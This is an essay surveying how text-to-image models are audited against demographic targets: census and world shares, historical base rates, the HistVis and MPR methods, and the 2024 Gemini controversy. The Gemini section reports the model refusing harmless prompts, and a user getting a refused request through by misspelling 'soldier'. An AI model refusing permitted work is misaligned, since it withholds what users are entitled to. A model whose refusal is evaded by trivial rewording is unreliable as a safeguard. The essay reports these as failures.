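*Newer Is Not Fairer* supports the same conclusion. Women were underrepresented by an average of 27 percentage points in Stable Diffusion 1.5, 28 in version 2.1, 31 in SDXL and 20 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and the shortfall was larger in occupations the paper classes as female. For scientists, the disparity clearly comes from the models, since women hold 48 percent of those jobs in the US figures but appeared in only 1 to 18 percent of the pictures.

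### Comparing pictures with US data by surname, place and job

Most audits that compare generated people with real statistics use occupations. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) added surnames and places. They borrowed the idea from US discrimination law, where courts accept that a seemingly neutral fact, such as a name or neighborhood, can stand in for race. They wrote prompts for a person with one of 50 jobs, from one of 50 places or with one of 50 surnames, and generated 100 portraits per prompt with each of three models. A fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled each person's apparent race. They then measured the total variation distance between the labeled racial distribution and US Census Bureau data for the same job, place or surname.

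| Model | Places | Jobs | Surnames | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Schnell | 0.299 | 0.330 | 0.302 | 0.310 |
| Imagen 4 Fast | 0.325 | 0.313 | 0.299 | 0.312 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.523 | 0.452 |

Even for the two models closest to the census, nearly a third of the pictures would have to show someone of another race to match it. The averages are for this set of prompts, for which the researchers chose the jobs, places and surnames most associated with each racial group.

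All three models underrepresented Black people. Imagen 4 Fast, a Google model, produced only 172 pictures labeled as Black, about 1 percent of its total. It fell short of the census share for every prompt where that share was above 5 percent, including "a person from Baltimore". Surnames closely tied to one national origin, such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim, gave distances below 0.1 on all three models. Surnames common among Black Americans, such as Charles, gave larger distances. The models evidently respond to names that suggest a country of origin, but much less to names whose link with race comes from American history.

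Stable Diffusion was furthest from US data partly because it generated so many Asian people, including as chief executives and actors. Mucher and colleagues point out that its output would look closer to the world's population. It also had the widest range of skin tones and the darkest average, so it would rank first for skin-tone variety despite ranking last for closeness to census data. The results for Hispanic people are less reliable because the human labelers and Gemini often disagreed about who looked Hispanic.

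### Comparing faces with the world's population

Wei and colleagues audited eight models with a neutral prompt that gave no job, place or name, so they compared the generated faces with a much broader reference, the world population.

| Model | Women | Black | Under 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteus | 3.0% | 0.9% | 91.6% |
| Qwen | 12.7% | 20.1% | 82.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 17.2% | 13.9% | 97.4% |
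| FLUX | 36.0% | 8.8% | 78.5% |
| Kolors | 46.2% | 0.3% | 93.0% |
| Wan2.1 | 47.2% | 20.0% | 98.1% |
| Hunyuan | 82.2% | 0.1% | 94.9% |
| SANA | 95.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| World population | 49.7% | 16.9% | 62.7% |

Across the eight models, women average 42 percent of the faces, not far from the world figure, but individual models range from 3 to 95 percent. Averages also hide large differences behind one of the audit's main findings, that Western and Chinese models have similar biases. The two group averages are close, but models within each group differ far more than the groups do. Wan2.1 came close to the world's shares of women and Black people without any fairness method, yet nearly all its faces were under 40. The world figure for age includes children, so a target for adults would have fewer people under 40, and the models would miss it by more.

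The racial reference needs particular care because it assigns race mostly by region. Wei and colleagues counted people in Europe and North America as White, sub-Saharan Africa as Black, and East and Southeast Asia as Asian, with census corrections for countries such as the United States and Canada. They put India and Latin America into "Others". A Black Brazilian therefore counts as "Other", which lowers the Black target, and an Indian doctor who counts as Asian in US statistics does not count as Asian here. These errors are too small to explain why three models produced more than 80 percent White faces against a reference of 11 percent, but they could easily change the verdict on a model only a few points off.

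### Truthfulness and its costs

Supporters of this target can argue that pictures affect what viewers believe, and that a set of pictures with the real proportions at least does not mislead them. Users who want pictures to look like the world they know may agree, though their impressions can also be wrong. The target also comes from outside the company that built the model, so anyone can check the pictures against the official share, and the company cannot adjust that figure to suit its results.

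Mucher and colleagues add a legal consideration for US public bodies such as school districts. They argue that if the government required companies to meet set racial shares, this could count as compelled speech, whereas measuring pictures against census data is closer to a factual disclosure. They don't recommend demographic accuracy as a goal, but leave that choice to the institutions that buy the software.

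The main objection is that accurate pictures can make present inequality look normal. Naik and Nushi say that a model that matches labor statistics on their benchmark isn't necessarily fair, because the real distribution is biased. A match shows only that the model adds no further bias. Mucher and colleagues give the example of US lawyers, about 5 percent of whom are Black. They imagine a third grader who asks for a lawyer six times and sees a white man each time. A model that matched the 5 percent share exactly would still show her no Black lawyer in six pictures about 74 percent of the time.

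Defenders can reply that current models are so far off for many occupations that matching the statistics would remove most of the imbalance. Women, for example, would rise from at most 18 percent of generated scientists to 48 percent. But the target does least for the groups that are most excluded from a job. Women are 5.1 percent of US firefighters, and the four Stable Diffusion models already showed between 0 and 6 percent, so matching the statistics would change almost nothing.

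It is unclear how much harm demographically accurate pictures do. Wei and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by AlDahoul and colleagues in which AI-generated faces that left groups out increased participants' racial and gender biases, while more inclusive faces could reduce them. The experiment supports concern about lopsided pictures in general, but it doesn't show whether pictures that match the true proportions do harm, or how they compare with pictures that show groups in equal shares.

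Another objection is that the data exist mainly for occupations. Naik and Nushi found that DALL-E 2 showed only men for traits such as "intelligent", "energetic" and "rational", but no agency records the gender split for such traits. A natural solution is to use the general adult population unless the prompt gives a reason not to. The surname and place data in Mucher and colleagues' audit also show that usable statistics exist for more than occupations. Data on combinations of attributes are harder to find. No worldwide table gives the share of young Black women, so Wei and colleagues multiplied the separate shares for young people, women and Black people. This assumes that the three attributes are independent, which is doubtful for age and race because sub-Saharan Africa has a much younger population than Europe.

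Official ethnic categories are also specific to each country. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed Hispanic or Latino workers by sex, occupation, class of worker* divides Hispanic workers into groups such as Mexican, Puerto Rican and Cuban, which reflect migration to the United States and would be of little use for describing the population of Mexico. A developer can use local categories and data for each country, but then has to decide which country an unspecified prompt refers to. The developer could use the user's location, but people in different countries would then get different pictures for the same words, which some will see as appropriate and others as hiding the rest of the world from them. Local categories would also need classifiers that can recognize them, and most audits use labels developed in the United States.

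### Prompts set in the past

A prompt such as "a doctor" gives no date, so it is reasonable to assume the present. For "a doctor in the 1920s", the argument from truthfulness counts against using present-day figures, such as women's 41.7 percent share of US physicians in 2025, because a set of pictures that matched them would give a false impression of the period. Women's share of US doctors rose by about 7 points between 2011 and 2025, and the error can be much larger over a century.

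For historical pictures, present-day figures can overstate or understate a group's share of an occupation, because groups have left occupations as well as entered them. Roles that have disappeared have no present-day figures. Using figures for a country's whole adult population doesn't solve the problem, because national populations change too. Someone who wants historical pictures to match reality needs statistics from the period, or an estimate where none survive.

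## Estimating a base rate from the prompt's era or setting

A base-rate target is a group's share of the people in a given role at a given time and place, written q(group | role, time, place). The prompt "a farmer in Sweden in 1750" specifies the role, time, and place, so only the figure has to be found. "A farmer in the 18th century" leaves out the place, and farmers in Sweden and Bengal looked different, so the target also depends on how much weight each place gets.

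### When the prompt omits the place

Call the prompt c, a possible setting s and a demographic group a. The target is then an average over settings:

q(a|c) = Σ P(s|c) q(a|s)

Here q(a|s) is the group's share within one setting, and P(s|c) is that setting's weight for this prompt. The weights add up to 1. In an invented example with two settings, White people are 95 percent of farmers in the first and 2 percent in the second.

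| Weight of first setting | Weight of second setting | Calculation | Target share of White people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 2% | 20.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 2% | 76.4% |

Both rows use the same historical figures, yet one target is nearly four times the other. Moving 10 percentage points of weight from one setting to the other changes the target by 9.3 points. Errors in the historical figures matter less here. If the true share in the first setting were 90 percent instead of 95, the target would fall by one point in the top row and four in the bottom row. As with present-day statistics, gender is usually less sensitive than ethnicity to the choice of place. If women were 30 percent of farmers in one setting and 40 percent in the other, the target would be between 30 and 40 percent whatever the weights.

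A developer who wants a target based on historical fact still has to choose how to weight each place, because the weights depend on what the prompt should mean, and historical records can't determine that. One option is to weight each place by the number of people who did the activity there, which would put most 18th-century farmers in Asia. Another is to favor the places the user probably has in mind, which for a prompt in English may often be in Europe or North America. A third is to weight every world region equally.

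The system in *Who Defines Fairness?* lets the user pick a scope, such as the United States or the world, and uses that scope's population shares as q, which gives one setting all the weight. In many other systems, a language model expands a short prompt before passing it to the image model. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) gives examples in which "a credit analyst" gains a modern office and "a home health aide" a cozy living room. Such details can fix the era and suggest a region without the user's knowledge, and the paper warns that the instructions behind the expansion can introduce demographic assumptions.

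Without any such step, the image model's training determines the result. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) tested two commercial models, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, with prompts that left the setting open. A classifier labeled more than 96 percent of the people as White. The prompts concerned the present, and weighting countries by population would give a far lower figure. A model's usual outputs are therefore no guide to the right weights. *Who Should Be Generated?* argues more generally, for text generation, that repeated outputs can estimate what a model produces but cannot determine what the target should be.

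The order of choices during generation also matters. A system that follows the formula should first draw a setting, then draw a person from that setting's population, and then make the clothes, buildings and landscape fit. Suppose a system instead draws faces from the 20.6 percent target but leaves the scenery to a model that nearly always depicts the first setting. About 79 percent of the people in those scenes would then belong to groups other than White, although the plausible figure there is 5 percent. Most of the pictures would be implausible even though the set matched its target. This is one way to produce over-diversification, which is demographic variety that the prompt's context makes implausible.

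When a prompt names a place, it is clear which population to use as the target, but the generated images may still not reflect it. Among the US prompts that Mucher and colleagues tested, results differed most from census data for surnames and places where Black people made up more than 40 percent of the population.

### Who counts as filling the role

The role also needs a definition. "A farmer" may mean a landowner, a tenant or anyone who worked in the fields, and the three groups could differ in gender and ethnicity.

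The base rate for an activity also depends on whether one counts people or occasions. In a hypothetical village of 100 men and 100 women, every woman cooks dinner 30 times a month, and half the men cook dinner once a month each. Men are a third of the people who cook, but they cook fewer than 2 percent of the dinners. The lower figure arguably fits the prompt "A person cooking dinner" better, because the prompt describes an occasion.

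Like places, time periods combine different populations. "In the 20th century" covers both 1905 and 1995, and in many countries the demographics of a given profession changed greatly between those dates. An estimate could weight each year equally, or it could give later years more weight because more people were alive then. A narrower description avoids some of these choices but leaves fewer records to draw on.

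### Documentary records

Where a good census, payroll, muster roll or parish register covers the right role, time and place, it is the best source for a base rate, because it counts real people and anyone with access can check the count. But such records don't cover every case. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025), in *Synthetic History*, considered a range of everyday activities over four centuries and concluded that they could not establish a factual baseline for all the cultures, regions and periods involved.

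Records also miss some people more often than others. Nineteenth-century censuses, for example, often left out the work of married women. The size of the resulting error depends on the difference in coverage between groups. Suppose that women were really 30 percent of a trade, and that the surviving register lists 90 percent of the men but only 60 percent of the women. Women's share of the register is then

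(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.18 / 0.81 = 22%

If historians know both coverage rates, they can reverse the calculation and recover the 30 percent. Usually they know the rates only roughly. If records cover 90 percent of men and somewhere between 40 and 90 percent of women, a recorded share of 22 percent women is compatible with a true share of 22 to 39 percent. Under-recording is therefore a reason to state the target as a range that extends higher for the under-recorded group. It is a weaker reason to abandon records, because even this range rules out a set of pictures with 5 percent or 80 percent women.

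If a register of 50 names includes no women, and the names are a random sample of the trade, women's true share could still be as high as about 6 percent (at the 95 percent confidence level). A target of exactly zero should have stronger support, such as a law or rule that kept the group out and evidence that people enforced it.

### HistVis: language-model estimates as a baseline

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić used a language model to supply the figures they could not find. Their dataset, HistVis, has 30,000 images, ten per prompt from each of three open models (SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 Schnell). The prompts use the template "A person [activity] in the [time period]" and combine 100 activities in 20 categories with ten periods: the five centuries from the 17th to the 21st, and the 1910s, 1930s, 1950s, 1970s and 1990s. People have done these activities, such as cooking dinner, praying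 or plowing a field, in every period, so that differences between periods would reflect the models' associations with the date.

For each activity and period, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o estimated the plausible percentages by gender and race. The researchers asked it to consider participants worldwide and not to focus on one region such as Europe. In the mixture formula, this means they chose global weights but left GPT-4o to determine their values. The published instructions are flawed because they list "Asian" alongside East Asian and Southeast Asian and omit Latino, although the results include a Latino share.

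The FairFace classifier labeled the faces in the images. The researchers then computed two scores for each group, where p is the group's share of the images and q̂ is GPT-4o's estimate:

Over = max(0, p − q̂)

Under = max(0, q̂ − p)

If 70 percent of the people a model depicts are men and GPT-4o estimates 55 percent, men are over-represented by 15 points and women are under-represented by 15. For a single prompt, the total variation distance by race is the sum of the over-representation scores of all racial groups.

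The table below gives results for FLUX.1 in seven of the 20 categories. The first two columns of figures are average over-representation minus average under-representation, so a negative number means the group appeared less often than GPT-4o estimated. The last column is the sum of the over-representation scores by race.

| Category | White people | Women | Total variation by race |
|---|---|---|---|
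| Art | +68 points | +44 points | 0.71 |
| Cooking and dining | +58 | −14 | 0.64 |
| Agriculture | +58 | +17 | 0.76 |
| Education and learning | +34 | +32 | 0.41 |
| Work and collaboration | +28 | +13 | 0.47 |
| Religion and spirituality | +18 | +3 | 0.53 |
| Urban life | +14 | +5 | 0.48 |

FLUX.1 showed more White people than GPT-4o estimated in all 20 categories, offset mostly by lower shares of East Asian and Indian people. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić report that White people were generally over-represented across all three models, and that the excess shrank by the 21st century. Other groups were also over-represented in some categories. In religion, for example, the share of Middle Eastern people was about 20 points above the estimate.

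This result depends heavily on the global weights. A set of pictures in which nearly all 18th-century farmers are White is far from the worldwide average but could be close to accurate for Europe. The finding suggests that the models' default setting for the past is much whiter than the world was, but it doesn't show that the people are implausible in the scenes where they appear.

The gender results are harder to interpret because the main text and the category averages conflict. According to the main text, FLUX.1 tends to over-represent men across the centuries, including in work and in cooking, where women are the majority in GPT-4o's estimates until the 20th century. But FLUX.1's category averages show women above the estimate in 16 of the 20 categories, including work. The main text discusses the five centuries, and the averages may also include the decades, which could explain part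 of the conflict. The row for crafts and labor also contains an error. It shows men under-represented by 28.7 points and women over-represented by 10.7, but the two figures should be equal because there are only two genders in the data.

SDXL produced 930 men and 70 women for the 17th century, while Stable Diffusion 3 produced 700 women and 300 men for the 1950s. The activities were the same in both sets, so these opposite gender skews are unlikely to reflect shared historical knowledge.

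HistVis also tested the pictures' style, which helps explain the demographic results. A classifier labeled 93 percent of SDXL's 17th-century pictures as engravings, and most of those from the other two models as paintings. This suggests that the models imitate the pictures that survive from a period, which are a selective record of who lived then. Style may also affect the demographic measurements, because FairFace was trained on photographs. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić checked it against DeepFace, another face classifier, which agreed on gender for 96 percent of a sample and on race for 91 percent. But two classifiers trained on photographs could make the same mistakes on engravings. The researchers had to exclude only about 4 percent of the images for unclear faces.

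The second was anachronism, meaning objects from the wrong period. GPT-4o listed likely anachronisms for each prompt, and three vision-language models voted on whether each one appeared. The votes matched the majority judgment of human raters 75 percent of the time. This method found at least one anachronism in about a fifth of Stable Diffusion 3's 19th-century pictures and a quarter of its 1930s pictures, but in under 7 percent of SDXL's pictures for every period. Some prompts about listening to music in the 18th century produced pictures with headphones. The word "music" evidently influenced these pictures more than the date did. A similar effect may explain why "education and learning" produced mostly women for the 17th and 18th centuries, although GPT-4o's estimates were mostly male.

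### Checking the estimates against history

The demographic part of HistVis depends on how accurate the language model's estimates are. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić tested four language models against statistics from Our World in Data, a website that compiles long-run figures on development. They measured the mean absolute error, the average difference in percentage points between an estimate and the recorded figure. The overall score averages eight errors, one each for men and women and one for each of six continents. The table gives the errors for men and women once because they are always equal.

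| Language model | Gender | Average of six continents | Overall | Europe, 19th century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.90 | 5.55 | 4.64 | 17.13 |
| LLaMA-3.2 | 2.49 | 5.61 | 4.83 | 27.63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.89 | 8.27 | 6.93 | 46.63 |
| Qwen2.5 | 5.02 | 8.54 | 7.66 | 13.63 |

(The paper's appendix calls the third model Claude 3.7.)

The gender estimates are fairly accurate, with an average error of about 2 points, which would rarely change the verdict on a set of generated pictures. The overall score understates the error in the geographical estimates because it counts the small gender error twice. Adding up GPT-4o's six continental errors and halving the sum gives a total variation distance of about 0.17. For the 19th century the distance is 0.25, meaning that GPT-4o put about a quarter of participants on the wrong continent.

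Relative errors are large for small groups. GPT-4o's average error for Oceania was 5.8 percentage points, though Oceania has less than 1 percent of the world's population. An underestimate can't be larger than the share itself, so if the recorded shares were anywhere near 1 percent, GPT-4o's estimates must have been many times too high. A target based on such estimates would substantially over-represent Pacific Islanders and Australians.

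The test also covers only three of the 20 categories (education, agriculture, and work) and nothing before the 19th century, so it leaves the 17th- and 18th-century baselines unchecked. It measures continents instead of race because Our World in Data has no racial statistics and De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić considered it reductive to convert countries into races. Their concern is reasonable, but it means that nobody has checked the racial estimates used in the main analysis. The true error may also be larger for the other 17 categories. The three tested categories have historical statistics because governments and scholars took an interest in them, and a language model was probably trained on more text about them than about, say, who wrapped gifts in the 1600s.

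Repeating the FLUX.1 analysis with LLaMA-3.2 instead of GPT-4o gave nearly the same results. The excess of White people in agriculture, for example, was 58.5 points rather than 58.0. But the two language models learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weak evidence that either model's estimates are right.

These errors matter little when the gap is large. An excess of 58 points is well beyond even the 17-point error for 19th-century Europe, but a baseline error of that size could account for the whole 14-point excess for urban life. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić describe the estimates as a coarse approximation for finding major divergences, not a substitute for historical records or expert judgment.

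### Confident numbers without records

A language model will generate demographic percentages for 17th-century cooks even if no one ever counted them. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that asking the model for its confidence does not solve this problem, because the answer is also generated text. It argues that a model learns how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do, and that by default it does not decline to answer.

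Experiments give this argument some support. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 15 leading language models answered 200 multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence. One of the four categories consisted of questions with unknowable answers. Several models were reasonably accurate but had worse confidence scores than calibrated random guessing. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), about 15 percent of the strongly worded answers that GPT-4o gave to exam-style questions were wrong. GPT-4o could have learned the answers to those questions, whereas there may be no text with a correct figure for the share of women among 17th-century market traders worldwide.

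*OpenEstimate* (2025) comes closer to the task because it tested six language models on estimating real-world quantities. Most did no better than an estimate from five data points sampled from the true distribution, and some did significantly worse. If historical shares were equally hard to estimate, the results would be very rough. For example, a random sample of five people from a trade that is 10 percent women includes no women 59 percent of the time. Newer models may do better, but no model can recover a share that nobody counted and that can't be inferred from other evidence.

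The same study found that a language model's estimate can still be useful when combined with data. Suppose a model estimates that women were 30 percent of a trade, and the auditor decides to give this guess as much influence as five observed people. A surviving register lists 50 people, 5 of them women. The combined estimate is

(0.30 × 5 + 5) / (5 + 50) = 6.5 / 55 = 12%

The register has the most influence on the result, as it should. With no register, the result would still be 30 percent, but its low weight would show that the figure should be treated as a guess. A developer can also require the language model to cite a source for each figure, or give it retrieved text such as Wikipedia articles. Standard methods for correcting a model's stated confidence help less here because they need similar questions with known answers, and few exist for most roles before the 19th century.

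The objection about false confidence therefore applies strongly to using a language model's estimates alone as exact targets, but much less to using them to flag a set of pictures for a historian to examine.

### A worst-case gap from a reference set

Another possible way to estimate a base rate is to search for pictures of the role, label the people in them and use the resulting shares as the target. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (Jung, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach for a historical prompt to demonstrate a more general measure.

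Multi-Group Proportional Representation, or MPR, compares generated images with a reference set. The auditor chooses a collection C of functions that each turn an image into a number. A simple one gives 1 if the person is a woman and 0 otherwise, so its average over a set of images is the share of women. For every function, the auditor takes the average over the generated images and the average over the reference set, and MPR is the largest difference:

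MPR(C, G, R) = sup |E_G[c(X)] − E_R[c(X)]|, taken over all c in C

Here G is the distribution of generated images for the prompt, R is the reference distribution, E is an average and "sup" is the largest value. Taking the largest value means that good results for some groups can't offset a large gap for another.

The choice of functions in C determines which groups MPR can detect. For a set of half young women and half old men, MPR against equal shares is zero if C covers only gender and age separately, but at least 0.25 if C also includes "is a young woman". Jung and colleagues often use decision trees, which sort images by a series of yes-or-no questions and give each resulting group +1 or −1. They prove that, for these trees, MPR is twice the largest total variation distance over any set of attributes that the tree can use. Deeper trees detect more specific combinations but need more images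 for a reliable result.

The reference set can change with the prompt, so the measure suits historical targets. Jung and colleagues give the example of an athlete at the 2022 FIFA World Cup, a men's tournament, for which an auditor shouldn't penalize a model for showing no women. They also mention Google Gemini's images of racially diverse German soldiers in 1943.

### The programmers of the ENIAC

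Jung and colleagues used the prompt "A photo of a computer programmer for the ENIAC" for their historical test. The ENIAC was an early American electronic computer whose first programmers were six women. Jung and colleagues took the top 100 Google image results for the prompt as the reference set and compared them with a reference of equal shares. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on its own and with four methods designed to make its output fairer.

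| Method | Gap from equal shares | Gap from image-search results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| EntiGen | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| UCE | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.33 | 0.83 |

Fair Diffusion worked as its designers intended and almost achieved equal shares, but equal shares were the wrong target for this prompt. About half the programmers it generated were men, although the historical team had no men. The target made women less visible than they were in the actual team, which shows that a base rate doesn't always favor the group that dominates a profession today.

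The numbers also show that the reference was imprecise. In the first four rows, the second gap is exactly 0.29 larger than the first. If each gap is the plain difference in women's share, a women-only reference would have made the second gap 0.50 larger, so an increase of 0.29 means that women were about 79 percent of the people in the search results. (If the gaps are doubled, as in the decision-tree formula, the figure is about 65 percent.) This fits the main text, which says the results showed mostly women, but not the supplement, which says they showed only women. The parity methods would have done worse against the six real programmers than the table shows.

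ITI-GEN is the exception. Its gaps differ by 0.50, as they would if the reference were all women. Jung and colleagues conclude that ITI-GEN had the highest disparity of the methods they tested. If its score does come from a different reference, its gap from the 79 percent reference would be about 0.62, slightly smaller than the unadjusted model's 0.69.

### Image search and popular belief

Image results reflect which pictures websites publish and how a search engine ranks them. The same photograph can appear many times, and a search for programmers may return pictures of engineers, actors or museum visitors. In the ENIAC results, the roughly 21 percent who were not women may well include such people. A percentage estimated from 100 images would also have a standard error of about 4 percentage points even if the images were a random sample, which the top results of a search are not.

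For the ENIAC, popular belief happened to point in the right direction, but it might not have. The history is described as an untold story in the subtitle of a 2022 book that Jung and colleagues cite. A search made before historians drew attention to the six women might have returned mostly pictures of the men who designed the machine. The reference would then have been mostly male, and the unadjusted model, which generated a large majority of men, might have scored well.

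The objection that image search repeats popular belief is most serious where belief and history differ, which is also where a base rate would be most useful. For well-documented people and events, an auditor can compare the results with written records, but those records can also supply the target directly. Retrieved pictures are more useful for questions that written figures don't answer, such as what people wore. They may also help identify the setting that most users associate with a prompt, if the developer wants to weight settings by users' expectations.

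### Plausibility as one standard among several

Jung and colleagues write that accurate images for the ENIAC prompt should show only women. They also acknowledge that people disagree about what counts as appropriate representation, and that historical data may reflect the biases of its time.

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić call historical plausibility "one possible evaluation axis", alongside cultural sensitivity, aesthetic quality and faithfulness to the prompt. They do not regard it as an expected standard or wish to prescribe a correct way of depicting the past. On their view, a large gap between a model's output and the baseline is information about the model, and whether to close it is a separate decision. A textbook publisher might want to close the gap, while a theater company planning a production with a mixed cast might want to keep it, even if both accept the same estimate of the historical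 population.

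## What each target implies for historical prompts

A wrong target is easiest to notice in historical images, because many viewers know who took part in a famous event. Users noticed such errors in images from Google's chatbot Gemini in February 2024, about three weeks after it began generating pictures of people.

### Google's Gemini in February 2024

*Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (Axios, 2024) reported complaints that Gemini had drawn Black founding fathers, a female pope, and gay couples for users who asked for straight ones. The Bangkok Post described a user who asked for an image of a German soldier in 1943. Gemini refused at first, but when the user misspelled "soldier", it returned several people of color in German uniforms.

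Much of the criticism came from the political right. Elon Musk called the errors "racist and anti-civilizational", and the Associated Press reported that some users accused the tool of anti-white bias. Google admitted the problem on February 21, announced on February 22 that it was pausing the generation of all pictures of people, and published a longer explanation on February 23.

Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, wrote that explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Over time the model also became much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. The user who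 asked for a German soldier seems to have run into both problems, first the refusal and then the unwanted variety.

Raghavan wanted a range of people for open requests and accuracy for requests that specify a type of person or a historical context. By his account, Google mistakenly applied the first policy to requests that called for the second. He didn't explain how the tuning worked or say whether it aimed for equal shares or some other mix.

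Gemini began generating pictures of people again in August 2024 with a new model, Imagen 3. Paying subscribers got an early version first, starting in English, according to Google's *New in Gemini*. Google cited technical improvements, better evaluation sets and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. It ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals and any pictures of minors. It did not say how Gemini would now choose the people in a historical scene. Free users received Imagen 3 in October without the ability to generate people (9to5Google, 2024), and began to receive that ability later, according to 9to5Google's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*.

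### Five prompts under three targets

The table below applies each target to five historical prompts. The equal shares use two genders and the seven racial groups of the FairFace classifier. The present-day column uses a plausible current population for each prompt, though a developer could choose others.

| Prompt | Equal shares | Present-day statistics | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signers of the US Declaration of Independence | 14.3% White, 50% women | US workers: 75.7% White, 46.8% women | All White men |
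| German soldiers in 1943 | 14.3% White, 50% women | Germany's armed forces now: mostly men, some women | Nearly all White, all men |
| Cowboys in the American West of the 1870s | 14.3% Black, 50% women | US workers: 12.7% Black, 46.8% women | Estimates from about 4% to 25% Black, few women |
| A farmer in the 18th century | 14.3% White, 50% women | World population: about 11% White, 49.7% women | Depends on the weight of each region |
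| A pope | 14.3% White, 50% women | One living man | All men, mostly European |

Equal shares are the same in every row because they depend only on the list of groups. For the signers, they make an accurate picture almost impossible. If a system draws five faces independently, the chance that all five are White is

(1/7)⁵ = 1/16,807

The chance that all five are White men is (1/14)⁵, or about one in 538,000.

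Even with present-day US figures as the target, nearly every picture of five signers would include someone who could not have signed. Five faces with the racial mix of US workers would all be White about 25 percent of the time, but they would all be White men only about 1 percent of the time if gender and race are independent.

For the pope, however, the present-day target and the base rate agree on gender, because the Catholic Church still admits only men to the office. Current figures can work for a historical prompt when the relevant rule hasn't changed.

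The base rate is the only target that depends on the history, but also the only one with uncertain entries. A developer can compute equal shares for all five prompts in a minute, but finding the base rates for the cowboy and farmer rows requires research and a decision about what the prompt means.

### Known individuals and narrow roles

The Declaration of Independence has 56 signers, all White men whose names are known. When the individuals are known, an image has to do more than match the group's demographics. Five anonymous White men in wigs would match the base rate without depicting any of the signers. Benjamin Franklin was 70 and Edward Rutledge 26 when they signed, so a picture that makes them look the same age is wrong even if it gets their gender and ethnicity right.

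The signers of the Declaration of Independence are known individuals, all of them white, so a picture that shows even one as Black is inaccurate. Black cowboys existed, so including one doesn't make a picture inaccurate, even if only 4 percent of cowboys were Black. Only a larger set of pictures can misrepresent their share. An auditor should therefore check pictures of known individuals one at a time and pictures of people from a population as a set.

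Restrictions on depicting real people complicate this check. A service that does not allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals can refuse to show the signers of the Declaration of Independence, show them in a painted style, or show anonymous men in their place. The anonymous men should all be White, as the signers were. Other people in the scene can be more varied, since a Philadelphia street in 1776 could include Black residents, both free and enslaved, and women of any group.

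German soldiers in 1943 are a harder case because there were millions of them and they can't all be identified individually. Demographic shares are meaningful for a group this large, but it had little demographic variety. Women worked for the German military as auxiliaries, not as soldiers, and the great majority of the soldiers were White Europeans. The army also recruited Indian prisoners of war and men from Soviet Central Asia, mostly into separate units. A target of zero for every Asian group would therefore be wrong, but so would adding one Indian man at random to a squad of Germans. A system designed to include these soldiers should choose the unit first and then the men in it.

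With equal shares, six out of seven soldiers generated for this prompt would belong to groups other than White, and some would be Black. Apart from any numerical inaccuracy, pictures of Black soldiers may offend people because the Nazi state persecuted Black people and the pictures show them as its agents.

### Stated and implied constraints

Gemini drew gay couples for users who asked for straight ones. A developer can prevent this error by leaving any attribute that the user specifies unchanged. Images of a female pope are harder to prevent because the prompt may not mention gender, so the system has to know that only men can become pope.

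*Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivBench, a benchmark of 60 short prompts. Of these, 20 leave gender and race open, 20 fix the gender and 20 fix the race. The meaning of a word can fix an attribute, as with "actress", and so can an institutional or historical rule, as with the pope, who must be a baptized man. The record of a well-documented group can also fix an attribute, as with US presidents, none of whom has been a woman. The researchers looked up the members of such groups in Wikidata, a public database. A search for the kings of France returned only men, so they labeled that group male.

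A rule that excludes women is a stronger reason to generate only men than a historical record that happens to include no women. The Church's rule means that every pope will be a man unless the Church changes it. All US presidents so far have been men, but no law requires this, and someone who types "a president of the United States" without a date might be imagining a future president. This doesn't matter for "a US president in the 19th century", because nobody can join that group any more.

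A constraint on one attribute leaves the others open. The Catholic Church requires popes to be men but has no rule about their ethnicity, so a system that turned off all variety for "pope" would add a restriction the Church does not have. Although most popes have been European, a user who asks for "a pope" could reasonably receive an African or Asian man, while a user who asks for "a 16th-century pope" should receive a European.

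DivBench treats "farmer" as leaving race open and "medieval European farmer" as fixing it. "A farmer in the 18th century" is between the two. The date doesn't rule out any large ethnic group, so the target depends on how much weight each region gets. Equal shares would make Latin American farmers appear as often as East Asian ones, although far more people farmed in East Asia.

Axios contrasted "show me a judge", for which a user might want diverse results, with "show me a judge from the 18th century", for which diversity would tamper with history. It overlooked that the second prompt names no place. The date is a good reason to expect men, but China, India and the Ottoman Empire also had judges in the 18th century. A set of White men in wigs is therefore accurate for England but misleading for the world.

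Some of DivBench's labels are debatable. It lists "Olympic medal winner" among the prompts with a fixed race, although athletes of many ethnicities have won medals. A wrong label like this would lead an auditor to penalize a model for accurate variety. Any system that sorts prompts into open and fixed needs someone to review the labels.

### Depicting the past and reimagining it

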